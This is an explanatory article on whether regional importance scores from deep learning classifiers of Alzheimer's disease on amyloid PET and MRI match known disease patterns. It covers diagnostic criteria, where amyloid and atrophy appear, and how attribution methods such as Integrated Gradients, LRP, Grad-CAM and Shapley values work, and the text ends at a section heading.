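# Do AI explanations of Alzheimer's diagnosis from amyloid PET and MRI match known disease patterns?

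## What amyloid PET and MRI show, and where Alzheimer's disease is expected

Alzheimer's disease is a progressive brain disease and the most common cause of dementia, a loss of memory and thinking severe enough to end a person's independence. It accounts for 50–70% of dementia cases, according to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Neuroimaging of Alzheimer's Disease* (Taiyeb Khosroshahi, Morsali and colleagues, 2025). Two proteins accumulate in the brain as the disease develops. Amyloid-β forms deposits called amyloid plaques between nerve cells, while tau forms tangles inside them. Nerve cells then lose their connections and die, and the tissue shrinks, which is called atrophy.

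Most patients pass through mild cognitive impairment (MCI) before dementia. Someone with MCI scores below the normal range on tests of memory or thinking but still manages daily life alone, perhaps more slowly or with more mistakes. The term describes a level of impairment, whatever the cause. Alzheimer's disease is a common cause, but depression, medication, damaged blood vessels and other brain diseases can also cause it.

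Amyloid PET measures plaques in a living brain, and structural MRI measures the size and shape of its tissues. Researchers have trained deep learning models (neural networks with many layers, which learn patterns from labelled examples) to use one or both scans to classify a person as cognitively normal, mildly impaired or having Alzheimer's disease. Nobody can tell why a network gave a classification by reading its millions of internal numbers, so researchers also compute regional importance scores, which measure how much each brain region counted in the model's output, by a stated method. Papers often report that the highest-scoring regions are known sites of Alzheimer's disease and present the match as evidence that the model is sound. Judging the match requires a reference pattern, based on medical evidence, of the regions where disease should show on a given scan and the regions that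 should be spared. Amyloid PET and MRI have different reference patterns, and parts of both are not fully settled.

### Clinical and biological diagnosis

For most of the twentieth century, doctors diagnosed Alzheimer's disease from symptoms: a gradual onset, a steady decline, a characteristic pattern of memory and thinking problems, and no better explanation. The standard 1984 criteria relied on these symptoms. A 2011 revision added biomarkers, which are measurable signs of the disease process in scans, spinal fluid or blood. In 2018, a research framework defined the disease itself by amyloid and tau, with MCI and dementia as stages of its progression (*Perspectives from Alzheimer's Disease Research Centers site directors*, 2026).

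The current diagnostic criteria come from a working group of the Alzheimer's Association. *Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) defines the disease as a biological process that begins when plaques and tangles appear, while the person still has no symptoms. Under these criteria, an abnormal amyloid PET scan is enough for a diagnosis, as is an abnormal result on certain spinal-fluid tests or on a blood test of equal accuracy. An MRI scan is not enough, because many brain diseases shrink tissue, and the criteria therefore class atrophy as a non-specific marker. Symptoms are not enough either, since other diseases can cause the same ones.

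Jack and colleagues support the rule with autopsy records. Of 4,637 people who had had symptoms and whose brains contained moderate or frequent plaques, 95% also had enough tangles to meet the pathologist's definition of the disease. Of 252 people with the same density of plaques but no symptoms, 74% did. This evidence about positive scans is indirect, because it uses plaques found at autopsy in place of abnormal scans, given that PET reliably detects plaques only from about the moderate level upward. The inference looks safe for patients with symptoms but is weaker for people without them, where Jack and colleagues rely partly on the expectation that the other 26% would have progressed had they lived longer.

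The International Working Group, a panel of dementia specialists, published a rival position in the same year. It reserves the diagnosis for people who have both a fitting clinical picture and positive biomarkers, and treats people with positive biomarkers and normal cognition as at risk. The reason, according to Villain (2025) in *Disentangling risk of progression and clinical trajectories in preclinical AD*, is that cognitively normal people whose only abnormality is amyloid have a 5–31% risk of progressing, whereas progression is close to certain once tau has also spread through the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The disagreement was still unresolved in June 2026, when Terman (2026) compared the two frameworks in *Biomarkers, diagnosis, and the meaning of disease*. It affects clinical practice less than it might, because both groups accept that doctors should for now diagnose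 only people with symptoms (*Provider and patient perspectives on the diagnosis and treatment of Alzheimer's disease*, 2026).

When Jack and colleagues wrote the 2024 criteria, regulators had approved no blood test for Alzheimer's disease. The US Food and Drug Administration has since cleared several for patients with cognitive symptoms, as Li, Deek and colleagues (2026) note in *SUPRA*, so a biological diagnosis no longer requires a PET scan or a spinal tap. But a blood test does not show where in the brain the amyloid lies, which is what a reference pattern describes.

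### What amyloid PET measures

For positron emission tomography (PET), a technician injects a small dose of a radioactive tracer, and a ring of detectors records where the tracer collects. Amyloid tracers bind to the fibrous amyloid in plaques. The raw signal also varies with the dose, the size of the body and the time since the injection, so researchers divide it by the signal from a part of the same brain where they expect little amyloid. The result is the standardized uptake value ratio, or SUVR:

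SUVR of a region = average tracer signal in that region ÷ average tracer signal in a comparison region

The comparison region is often the cerebellum, at the lower back of the brain. An SUVR of 1.4 in part of the cortex then means the signal there is 40% higher than in the cerebellum.

Researchers classify scans as positive or negative by averaging the SUVR over a large part of the cortex and applying a cut-off. The cut-off depends on how the scans were processed. Baron, Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *When Brains Disagree*, used the standard value of 1.11 for scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), the large North American study that supplies most of the data for this research. Li and colleagues used ADNI scans in a different standardized form and found that a cut-off of 1.29 best reproduced the official classification. Palmqvist, Schöll and colleagues (2017),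 in *Earliest accumulation of β-amyloid occurs within the default-mode network*, used 0.87 with a different comparison region. SUVRs from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the scans were processed the same way. The Centiloid scale addresses this by converting results so that 0 corresponds to healthy young adults and 100 to typical Alzheimer's dementia.

In the clinic, specialists read the scans by eye. They call a scan positive if the signal is raised in at least one of four or five regions: the frontal lobe, the posterior cingulate and precuneus, the parietal lobe, the lateral temporal lobe and, for one tracer, the striatum, a cluster of nuclei deep in the brain. *The Spatial-Temporal Ordering of Amyloid Pathology and Opportunities for PET Imaging* (Fantoni, Collij and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. According to Jack and colleagues, visual reading with the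 tracer florbetapir identified 96% of people whose autopsy within a year found moderate or frequent plaques, and gave no false positives among the others.

Amyloid tracers bind to plaques, but also to white matter (the bundles of nerve fibres beneath the cortex) and to the brainstem, which contains many such fibres. Both areas are therefore bright even in a brain without amyloid, where white matter is brighter than the cortex. The strength of this non-specific binding differs between tracers, as Levin, Jelistratova and colleagues (2021) note in *In vivo staging of regional amyloid progression*. The cortex also has a background signal, which varies by region. In *Early detection of amyloid load using 18F-florbetaben PET* (2021), the order in which regions appeared to become abnormal changed once the analysis accounted for each region's own background and range.

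PET also blurs details smaller than several millimetres, which is about the thickness of the cortex or more, so signal from bright white matter spills into the grey matter beside it. Atrophy lowers the cortical signal even if plaque density has not changed, because a thinner cortex fills less of each voxel. An amyloid PET scan therefore carries a little information about brain structure as well as amyloid.

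Post-mortem studies find plaques in the brainstem and cerebellum at the very end of the disease, as Sakr, Grothe and colleagues (2019) summarise in *Applicability of in vivo staging of regional amyloid burden*. A high score in the brainstem on a PET scan could therefore in principle be a sign of disease, but it is a poor candidate because the tracer binds there in everyone and plaques appear there long after they are widespread in the cortex.

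### Where amyloid appears early and late

The best-known early sites are the precuneus and the posterior cingulate cortex, which are next to each other on the inner surface of each hemisphere toward the back, and the medial orbitofrontal cortex, near the midline above the eyes. Much of the evidence comes from Palmqvist and colleagues, who studied people with abnormal amyloid levels in spinal fluid but a normal PET scan. They reasoned that these people must have only just begun to accumulate plaques, because spinal fluid turns abnormal slightly before PET does. They compared the yearly rise in SUVR across 68 cortical regions in 59 such people from ADNI with the rise in 218 people who were normal on both measures. SUVR rose faster in the early accumulators in 15 regions. It rose by 2.7% a year in their right posterior cingulate, compared with 0.9% in the normal group, by 2.5% compared with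 0.4% in the left medial orbitofrontal cortex, and by 2.3% compared with 0.7% in the left precuneus. The pattern also held in a separate Swedish cohort.

Other studies found the earliest amyloid in different regions. A 2021 analysis of florbetapir scans, *Partial Volume Correction Increases the Sensitivity of 18F-Florbetapir-Positron Emission Tomography*, found the first rise in the inferior temporal gyrus (the lower side of the temporal lobe), neighbouring temporo-occipital areas, the precuneus, the superior parietal lobe and the upper medial frontal cortex. Levin and colleagues used a different tracer to scan 220 people with a mean age of 61, most of whom had a parent with Alzheimer's dementia. They ranked regions by how often each was positive, and their earliest stage included the midline regions, the inferior temporal lobe and the lateral temporo-parietal cortex. Fantoni and colleagues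 reviewed the field and concluded that the position of the temporal regions in the sequence varies remarkably between studies, and that early temporal signal appears mainly in studies that used florbetapir.

There is also some doubt about whether plaques appear first in the midline regions. Autopsy studies find them in the lateral temporal, frontal and parietal cortex earlier than in the medial cortex, the reverse of the PET order. Fantoni and colleagues describe a comparison in 106 people who had both a scan and an autopsy. When medial and lateral regions had similar amounts of plaque, readers called the medial regions positive in over 20% more cases. Medial cortex lies close to white matter and faces the cortex of the other hemisphere, so signal spills into it from both, whereas lateral cortex loses signal toward the skull. Some of the precuneus's early lead on PET may come from this spilled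 signal. That matters less for a model than for a pathologist, because a model learns from the images, where the midline signal appears early.

The broad order in which amyloid spreads is much better established than the detail. Association cortex, which combines information from several senses and systems, gains amyloid before the primary areas for movement, touch and vision. The cortex as a whole gains it before the deep structures. *PET staging of amyloidosis using striatum* (Hanseeuw, Betensky and colleagues, 2018) used scans from 1,433 people and follow-up scans over three years, and found that amyloid appeared in the cortex before the striatum, a deep structure. In the four-stage model of Levin and colleagues, the striatum turned positive in stage two, the primary sensorimotor cortex, hippocampus and amygdala in stage three, and the thalamus and the rear tip of the occipital lobe in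 stage four.

The early sites are useful for checking a model's scores mainly in people with normal cognition or MCI. By the time of dementia, most of the cortex is positive and regions differ only modestly, so a match with the precuneus is little more informative than a match with almost any other part of the association cortex. The primary sensorimotor cortex (the strips that control movement and receive touch) and the primary visual cortex (at the back of the brain) are more discriminating because they have little amyloid until the disease is advanced. Palmqvist and colleagues found almost no yearly rise there in the early accumulators (0.1% in the right precentral gyrus, the movement strip), compared with 2.1% in people whose fluid and scan were both abnormal. A model that scores these areas highest in people at an early stage does not match the reference pattern.

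The hippocampus is the region most people associate with Alzheimer's disease, but it holds few plaques. *The basics of PET molecular imaging in neurodegenerative disorders* (2025) lists the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, among the areas where plaques are scarce, along with the sensorimotor and occipital cortex. A high score for the hippocampus is therefore a weak match to the known disease pattern on amyloid PET but a strong one on MRI.

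### Where atrophy appears on structural MRI

Structural MRI uses magnetic fields and radio waves to produce a detailed image in which grey matter, white matter and fluid differ in brightness. Software can outline each region on the image and measure its volume, or measure the thickness of the cortex at each point. The scan does not directly detect amyloid or tau. It shows the tissue loss that follows them, but also tissue loss from other causes.

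The hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, and the entorhinal cortex, through which most of its input passes, are among the first regions to shrink. Taiyeb Khosroshahi and colleagues describe hippocampal atrophy as the best-established MRI marker of the disease. *A Quantitative Approach for Evaluating Disease Focus and Interpretability* (Tam, Liang and colleagues, 2024) grades neural networks against an explicit list whose top tier contains the hippocampus, the entorhinal cortex, the amygdala, the rest of the medial temporal lobe and enlarged ventricles. The ventricles, fluid-filled chambers in the middle of the brain, widen as fluid fills the space left by lost tissue, so their size reflects shrinkage across the whole brain. They also widen with normal ageing. Atrophy usually spreads from the medial temporal lobe to the rest of the temporal lobe and then to the parietal and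 frontal cortex. The primary sensorimotor cortex keeps its thickness until late.

Lists differ on the precentral cortex, which controls movement. Tam and colleagues include it in a second tier of regions that change in Alzheimer's disease, so an AI explanation that scores it highly partly matches their list. Under the more usual description, that high score counts as a miss. The table shows the typical pattern for both scans.

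| Region | Amyloid PET | Structural MRI |
|---|---|---|
| Precuneus, posterior cingulate, medial orbitofrontal cortex | Among the first to gain signal | Some thinning, usually after the medial temporal lobe |
| Lateral temporal and parietal cortex | Early or intermediate; studies disagree | Thins as atrophy spreads |
| Hippocampus, entorhinal cortex, amygdala | Little signal until late | Earliest and most marked atrophy |
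| Striatum, thalamus | Signal generally after the cortex | Not a typical site |
| Primary sensorimotor and visual cortex | Spared until late | Spared until late |
| Ventricles | Fluid, no plaques | Enlarged |
| White matter, brainstem | Bright in everyone from non-specific binding | Not a typical site |

### Patients who depart from the typical pattern

The table shows the pattern for the common, or typical, form of the disease, which starts with memory loss in later life. Jack and colleagues also recognise four variants, which begin with problems in language, vision and spatial sense, behaviour, or planning and reasoning. The visual variant, posterior cortical atrophy, shrinks the occipital and parietal cortex at the back of the brain. A patient with this variant may have severe trouble reading or reaching for objects while the hippocampus still looks normal.

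These variants change the MRI pattern far more than the amyloid pattern. Symptoms and atrophy follow the location of tau, and Jack and colleagues report no such close link with the location of amyloid. A patient with posterior cortical atrophy can have a fairly ordinary amyloid PET scan and a very unusual MRI. If a model gives the occipital cortex a high score on that patient's MRI, it may have identified the right tissue, but a comparison with the list of typical regions will count the score as an error.

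In genetic forms of Alzheimer's disease, amyloid appears early in the striatum, which lags behind the cortex in the common form. Nearly everyone with Down syndrome develops Alzheimer's pathology by middle age, because the extra chromosome carries the gene for the protein that amyloid-β comes from. In *The pattern of amyloid accumulation in the brains of adults with Down syndrome* (2016), every participant with amyloid in any other region also had it in the striatum. Families with rare inherited mutations show a similar early striatal signal. Jack and colleagues caution that the usual rules for calling a scan positive may need adjusting for both groups.

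Patients in ordinary clinics can also depart from the expected pattern. *ATNIVS biomarker heterogeneity in real-world patients receiving lecanemab* (2026) covers 53 patients who had a PET scan and started lecanemab, a drug that clears amyloid. In 11 of them (21%), the scan was positive in only some of the five standard regions, most often the frontal lobe. These patients had a mean age of 79, compared with 73 for the rest. Eleven people are too few to define a subtype, but a reference pattern describes a population, so a good explanation for one patient can look wrong when compared with it.

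### Why the two scans can disagree in the same person

Amyloid buildup and atrophy are separate processes that begin years apart. *The Centiloid Scale in Amyloid PET Imaging* (2026) estimates that plaques begin to build up 15–20 years before symptoms. Drawing on long-term studies, Jack and colleagues describe a sequence of amyloid, then tau, then loss of nerve cells, then symptoms. Palmqvist and colleagues found no association between the earliest stage of amyloid accumulation and atrophy. Much later, the amyloid signal levels off while tissue loss continues. A person in the early stage can therefore have a clearly positive PET scan and an unremarkable MRI.

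The opposite combination is also common, because ageing, vascular disease and LATE also shrink the brain. In LATE, the protein TDP-43 damages the hippocampus and the tissue around it in very old people. Jack and colleagues describe an 89-year-old man with slowly worsening memory whose doctors had treated him for years for probable Alzheimer's disease. His amyloid PET scan was abnormal, and both hippocampi had shrunk markedly, enough to account for his symptoms. But his tau PET scan was nearly normal, and he had lost far more tissue than it would explain. Jack and colleagues concluded that he probably had both LATE and Alzheimer's disease at an early biological stage.

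Baron and colleagues compared atrophy with amyloid in 2,884 pairs of MRI and amyloid PET scans from 1,358 ADNI participants. They scored atrophy with software that imitates radiologists' rating scales and split the PET scans at an SUVR of 1.11. People above and below the cut-off had comparable amounts of atrophy. Because the atrophy score was an average over the brain, this comparison alone doesn't show whether the location of atrophy predicts amyloid status.

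Experiments by Baron and colleagues partly close that gap. They trained neural networks to generate an artificial amyloid PET scan from the whole MRI scan, then checked whether the artificial scan fell on the correct side of the cut-off. They measured this by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positive and negative scans classified correctly, on which guessing scores 50%. One network, trained on people with every combination of amyloid and atrophy, reached 57.4%. When trained only on people who had both or neither, it reached 82.3% on new people of that sort and 19.0% on people who had one without the other. The drop to 19.0% follows almost directly from the design, because atrophy perfectly predicted amyloid in that training set. The test with blood markers is more persuasive. On 199 scan pairs with blood results available, the network that received only MRI reached 64.5%, while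 the same type of network with blood markers added reached 85.3%, so it could learn the task once it had the missing information.

Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different method. Their system combines MRI with a blood test to estimate a PET scan, and its estimates of cortical amyloid had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the true values in ADNI. Without the blood test, the estimated scans looked almost as good but the correlation fell to 0.21, so MRI carries some information about amyloid, but not much.

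The explanations of a model that takes both scans therefore have to be compared with a separate reference pattern for each scan. The regions important to the model on a person's PET scan may overlap little with those on the same person's MRI without indicating an error. The two scans can also suggest different labels. Someone with widespread amyloid and a full-sized hippocampus looks ill on PET and healthy on MRI, and the label in the data set depends on how that person did in a clinical assessment.

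### The data, the classification task and the performance measures

Most models in this field learn from two collections, ADNI and OASIS-3. ADNI has followed volunteers at sites across the United States and Canada since the mid-2000s, with repeated MRI and PET scans, spinal-fluid samples and cognitive tests. Li and colleagues list three tracers for its amyloid scans: florbetapir, florbetaben and NAV4694. OASIS-3, the third release of the Open Access Series of Imaging Studies, pools MRI and PET scans of more than a thousand people from about 30 years of studies of ageing and dementia by Washington University in St. Louis. Its amyloid tracers are florbetapir and Pittsburgh compound B.

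The model usually takes one or more scans and classifies the person as cognitively normal, having MCI or having Alzheimer's disease. Many papers leave out MCI and separate only the other two groups, which is easier. Tam and colleagues, for example, kept only people whose diagnosis of normal cognition or Alzheimer's disease stayed the same throughout follow-up, which excluded many of the ambiguous cases seen in memory clinics.

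The labels are mostly clinical diagnoses, which match the underlying biology only roughly. Palmqvist and colleagues analysed 473 people without dementia from ADNI. Of the 218 whose amyloid was normal both in spinal fluid and on PET, 53% had a diagnosis of MCI, presumably caused by something other than Alzheimer's disease. Of the 191 whose amyloid was abnormal on both measures, 23% were cognitively normal. A model that read amyloid perfectly would therefore disagree with many of these diagnoses. A model that predicts such labels very well has probably learned something besides amyloid, and atrophy is an obvious candidate.

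Three measures of performance recur:

- Accuracy is the share of all people whom the model labels correctly.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of people flagged as ill who are ill) and sensitivity (the share of ill people whom the model flags).
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

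All three measures compare the model's output with the label, regardless of which part of the scan produced that output. A model can therefore score highly on all of them for reasons unrelated to Alzheimer's disease, so researchers turn to regional importance scores.

### From a matching map to a model that clinicians can trust

When a paper reports that its model's most important regions include the hippocampus or the precuneus, and takes this as a reason for trust, the argument depends on four premises:

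1. The regional importance scores show what the model used.
2. The high-scoring regions are disease regions.
3. A model that uses disease regions is using disease signal.
4. A model that uses disease signal is safe for clinicians to rely on.

A match with the reference pattern is direct evidence only that the high-scoring regions are disease regions, and papers rarely argue for the other premises. The 89-year-old man's scans illustrate why a disease region may not carry a signal of the disease itself. The hippocampus is a well-known site of Alzheimer's damage, and a model that relied on his hippocampi would have agreed with his doctors' diagnosis, but the damage there was probably caused mostly by a different disease.

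## How a model's regional importance scores are computed

Researchers compute regional importance scores with several methods, which measure different things. This matters for the first of the four premises, that the scores show what a model used. Some methods measure how much the output would change if the scan changed slightly. Others divide the output among the parts of the scan, and others measure how the output changes when part of the scan is missing. A few models consist of many small sub-networks, one per brain region, and researchers treat the weight on each sub-network as the importance of its region.

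Nearly all classifiers produce one number per class, called a logit, and turn the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. Logits of 0, 0 and 2 for normal cognition, MCI and Alzheimer's disease give probabilities of about 11%, 11% and 79%. Adding the same amount to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Most importance scores explain a single class, typically Alzheimer's disease.

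### Gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how fast the model's Alzheimer's logit would change if one voxel (one of the small cubes that make up a 3D scan) became slightly brighter and all the others stayed the same. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes the gradients of all voxels in one backward pass, and their absolute values form a map.

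Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, describe two weaknesses of gradient maps. The maps are noisy, because neighbouring voxels of almost equal brightness can have very different gradients. They also fail when the output saturates, meaning that more evidence no longer changes it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with one input, where the output equals the input up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason the output isn't 0. Similarly, if a patient's hippocampus had shrunk so much that further shrinkage wouldn't change the output, a gradient map would show the hippocampus as unimportant.

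SmoothGrad deals with the noise. The researcher makes n copies of the scan, adds different random noise to each, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps:

SmoothGrad map = (1/n) × Σ map(scan + random noise)

The noise usually has a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range between the darkest and brightest points, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). The original paper, *SmoothGrad* (2017) by Smilkov and colleagues, also combined the procedure with other methods and found that the maps became more visually coherent. This finding concerns how easy the maps are to read. The averaged map still measures sensitivity, but across slightly altered versions of the scan.

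Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with saturation. It needs a baseline, a reference image that represents the absence of any signal. The researcher moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual scan x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the total change in the voxel:

score of voxel i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

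In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. The input changes by 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in output. In general, the scores of all voxels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Integrated Gradients therefore gives each voxel a score for its share of the change in output from the baseline. In practice, the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

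The baseline matters greatly for brain scans. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for photographs, since a network detects no object in it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common choices, such as the population average or a sample from the training data. With a black baseline, the formula multiplies the average gradient by the voxel's brightness. Fluid is dark on the usual type of structural MRI, so enlarged ventricles would get low scores even if the model relied heavily on them. Using an average healthy brain as the baseline would avoid this, and would give different scores for the same model and patient.

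### Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) also divides the output into shares, but without gradients. It starts from the network's score for Alzheimer's disease and passes this score, called relevance, backward one layer at a time to the voxels. Each unit divides the relevance it receives among the units that fed it, according to how much input each supplied. Under the conservation rule, the total stays the same from layer to layer.

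The versions of LRP differ in how they treat units that pushed the score down. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*, used a rule with an adjustable number β:

relevance sent to unit i = [(1 + β) × (i's positive input ÷ all positive input) − β × (i's negative input ÷ all negative input)] × relevance received

If a unit has a relevance of 1 and received inputs of +3, +1 and −2 from the previous layer, the three sources receive relevances of 0.75, 0.25 and 0 with β = 0, and 1.5, 0.5 and −1 with β = 1. Both sets add up to 1. Böhle and colleagues mostly used β = 0, because at higher values healthy-looking tissue can cancel the relevance of a small damaged area beside it.

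Böhle and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small pattern detectors called filters across a scan. The network had been trained to distinguish 193 Alzheimer's patients from 151 healthy people by their MRI scans. They compared LRP with guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients as it works back through the network. The average gradient maps of patients and healthy people looked much alike, whereas LRP gave patients far more relevance. Böhle and colleagues conclude that LRP shows what supports an Alzheimer's diagnosis in a particular patient, while gradients show which changes to the voxels would most affect the result. The distinction is sound, but the difference between the groups follows partly from LRP's conservation rule. LRP distributes the network's Alzheimer's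 score across the voxels, and healthy people have a low score, so their maps contain less relevance.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can produce different maps for two networks that give identical outputs for every possible scan, because the relevance passes through different internal units. Gradients and Integrated Gradients do not have this problem.

### Grad-CAM

A CNN's filters each produce a feature map, a grid recording where in the scan the filter found its pattern. Deeper layers detect more complex patterns on coarser grids. Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping (Grad-CAM), which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, usually works on the last of these layers:

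1. Compute the gradient of the class's logit with respect to every position in each feature map Aₖ.
2. Average the gradients over all positions, which gives one weight per map, αₖ.
3. At each position, add up αₖ × Aₖ over all maps and replace negative totals with zero.
4. Stretch the resulting grid to the size of the scan.

Suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. At a position where their values are 2 and 1, the weighted sum is 0.8. Where the values are 0 and 3, it is −0.6, which Grad-CAM sets to 0. The map highlights only positions where the features, on the whole, pushed the output toward the class. Because negative sums become 0, a well-preserved hippocampus that lowered the Alzheimer's logit looks the same on the map as a region with no effect.

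Grad-CAM is popular because it needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but its resolution is low for brain scans. The network of Böhle and colleagues shrinks a scan with 1 mm voxels about twelvefold in each direction before its last convolutional layer. Grad-CAM would therefore give one value per 12 mm block, and enlarging the map to the size of the scan would add no detail. A block near the hippocampus can also include parts of the amygdala, the neighbouring cortex and a ventricle.

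### Occlusion and permutation

Occlusion measures what the model loses without part of the scan. The researcher covers one patch, runs the model again and records the change:

importance of a patch = probability of the class on the full scan − probability with the patch covered

The procedure is easy to understand and works on any model, but it is slow. In *An Interpretable Machine Learning Model with Deep Learning-based Imaging Biomarkers*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) slid a cube 20 voxels wide over images of 150 × 180 × 150 voxels. Even without overlap, that takes more than 500 model runs per person.

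The result also depends on the patch size and on what fills the patch. Kang and colleagues used grey-matter maps, which record how much grey matter each voxel contains. On such a map a patch of zeros looks like complete atrophy, so covering a healthy hippocampus with zeros could raise the model's predicted probability of Alzheimer's disease. Munroe and colleagues point out that a covered scan is unlike anything in the training data, which alone may change the output. One remedy they describe, the swap test, moves a patch from the patient's scan into a healthy person's scan, so that the altered image still looks like a brain, and measures how the output changes.

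Regions can also get low scores because they are redundant. If the left and right hippocampus carry the same information and the model can use either one, covering one at a time may change its output little, so both score low.

Permutation importance applies the same idea to models that take a table of regional measurements. The researcher shuffles one column, such as left hippocampal volume, so that each person gets someone else's value, and measures how far performance falls. If accuracy drops from 0.80 to 0.74, the importance is 0.06. This score describes the model's behaviour across a whole data set and does not explain its output for any one patient.

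Retraining the model without an input is a third form of removal, which researchers often report as ablation. The retrained model can compensate by relying more on other inputs. If performance drops only slightly after retraining, other inputs can replace the missing information, but the original model may still have depended on it.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players who cooperated to earn it. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee used them in an explanation method called SHAP, which treats the model's inputs as the players and its output as the payoff. They proved that only one way of dividing the output has a certain set of desirable properties.

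Suppose a model's output is 0 with no regional information, 0.2 with hippocampal volume alone, 0.3 with the SUVR of the precuneus alone, and 0.6 with both. Hippocampal volume adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The precuneus adds 0.3 or 0.4, which gives 0.35. The two values add up to 0.6. For M inputs the formula averages over all orders:

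φᵢ = Σ [s! (M − s − 1)! / M!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other inputs, s is the number of inputs in S, and v is the output when the model has only those inputs. Vimbi, Shaffi and Mahmud (2024) derive the formula step by step in *Interpreting artificial intelligence models*. They also report that nearly 70% of explained Alzheimer's prediction studies from 2018 to September 2023 used SHAP or a related method, LIME. LIME switches random parts of one input on and off and fits a simple linear model to the results.

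An exact calculation with 28 regional inputs would need about 268 million subsets, so software approximates it. A harder problem is that most models need a value for every input, so the software has to fill in the missing ones. For a model that uses only the left hippocampus, filling in values from other people correctly gives the right hippocampus a score of zero, but many of the test cases are implausible brains with one large hippocampus and one tiny one. Filling in values that fit the person's other regions makes the brains realistic, but gives the right hippocampus credit for predicting the left. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are statistically independent, which brain regions are not.

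### Gating weights in a mixture-of-experts model

A mixture-of-experts model consists of several sub-networks, called experts, and a gating network that decides how much weight each expert gets. Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis via Multimodal Fusion of Regional Brain Experts*, built one called MREF-AD for amyloid PET and MRI. They divided the brain into 14 regions and gave each region one expert per scan, which makes 28, plus one for age, sex and other demographic data. Every expert m produces its own three logits, hₘ. The gating network produces a number zₘ for each expert, and a softmax turns these into gating weights that add up to 1:

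gₘ = exp(zₘ/τ) ÷ Σ exp(z/τ)

final probabilities = softmax(Σ gₘ × hₘ)

Zhuang and colleagues call the gating weights "a direct, probabilistic measure of feature importance". The weights are direct in one sense, since the model uses them itself and they don't have to be estimated afterwards. But each weight is only one factor in the product gₘ × hₘ, and hₘ may contribute nothing.

In an example with two experts and three classes, expert A has a weight of 0.6 and logits of (1, 1, 1), and expert B has a weight of 0.4 and logits of (0, 0, 2). The weighted sum is (0.6, 0.6, 1.4), and softmax gives the third class 52.7%. Dropping A's term and leaving B's unchanged gives (0, 0, 0.8), and the third class still gets 52.7%. A has the larger weight, but its logits are the same for every class, so its term doesn't affect the probabilities. Dropping B's term instead gives (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), and each class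 gets 33.3%.

A's weight affects the output indirectly, by reducing B's influence and making the output less certain. When a scan is missing, MREF-AD sets the weights of that scan's experts to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. If the same rule removed A, B would get a weight of 1 and the probability of the third class would rise to 78.7%. A clinician who saw A's weight of 0.6 would probably conclude, wrongly, that A's region was the main evidence for the diagnosis. A fairer measure multiplies each expert's weight by how far its logit for the class lies above its average logit across all classes. For the third class, this gives 0 for A and 0.53 for B.

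The weights also depend on the temperature τ used in training, and a lower temperature makes them differ more sharply. With two experts whose z values are 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives the first a weight of 73%, while 0.56, the lowest value in the best version of MREF-AD, gives it 86%. Zhuang and colleagues also added a training penalty that favors concentrating the weight on few experts. Because the weights differ between people, the gating network must use each person's data. A region could therefore affect the result by shifting weight between other experts, even if its own expert has a small weight.

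### Why the methods disagree

Sarpong and Commey argue that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method". Each one requires a choice, and the choice affects the scores.

| Method | What the score measures | A choice that changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Sensitivity to small changes | Amount of noise |
| Integrated Gradients | Share of the output relative to a baseline | Baseline |
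| LRP | Share of the output passed back through the layers | Rule for negative inputs |
| Grad-CAM | Location of patterns that favour the class | Layer |
| Occlusion | Change when a patch is covered | Patch size and filling |
| Permutation | Loss of performance over a data set | Performance measure |
| Shapley value | Average added output over all orders | Meaning of "absent" |
| Gating weight | Share in the mixture | Temperature and penalties |

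Scores can differ greatly between methods. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Some disagreements between methods have no right answer. For example, a model might output the smaller of two regional abnormality values, so that it responds only when both regions are abnormal. If the values are 1 and 3 and both baselines are 0, Integrated Gradients gives the first region all the credit, because its value is the smaller one all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each region half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who constructed the example, concede that preferring one result is somewhat subjective. Other disagreements occur because one method is wrong, and identifying that method takes experiments in which the researcher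 already knows the right region.

These scores describe the model's calculation, so a high score for the hippocampus doesn't show that damage there caused the patient's symptoms.

### From voxels to brain regions

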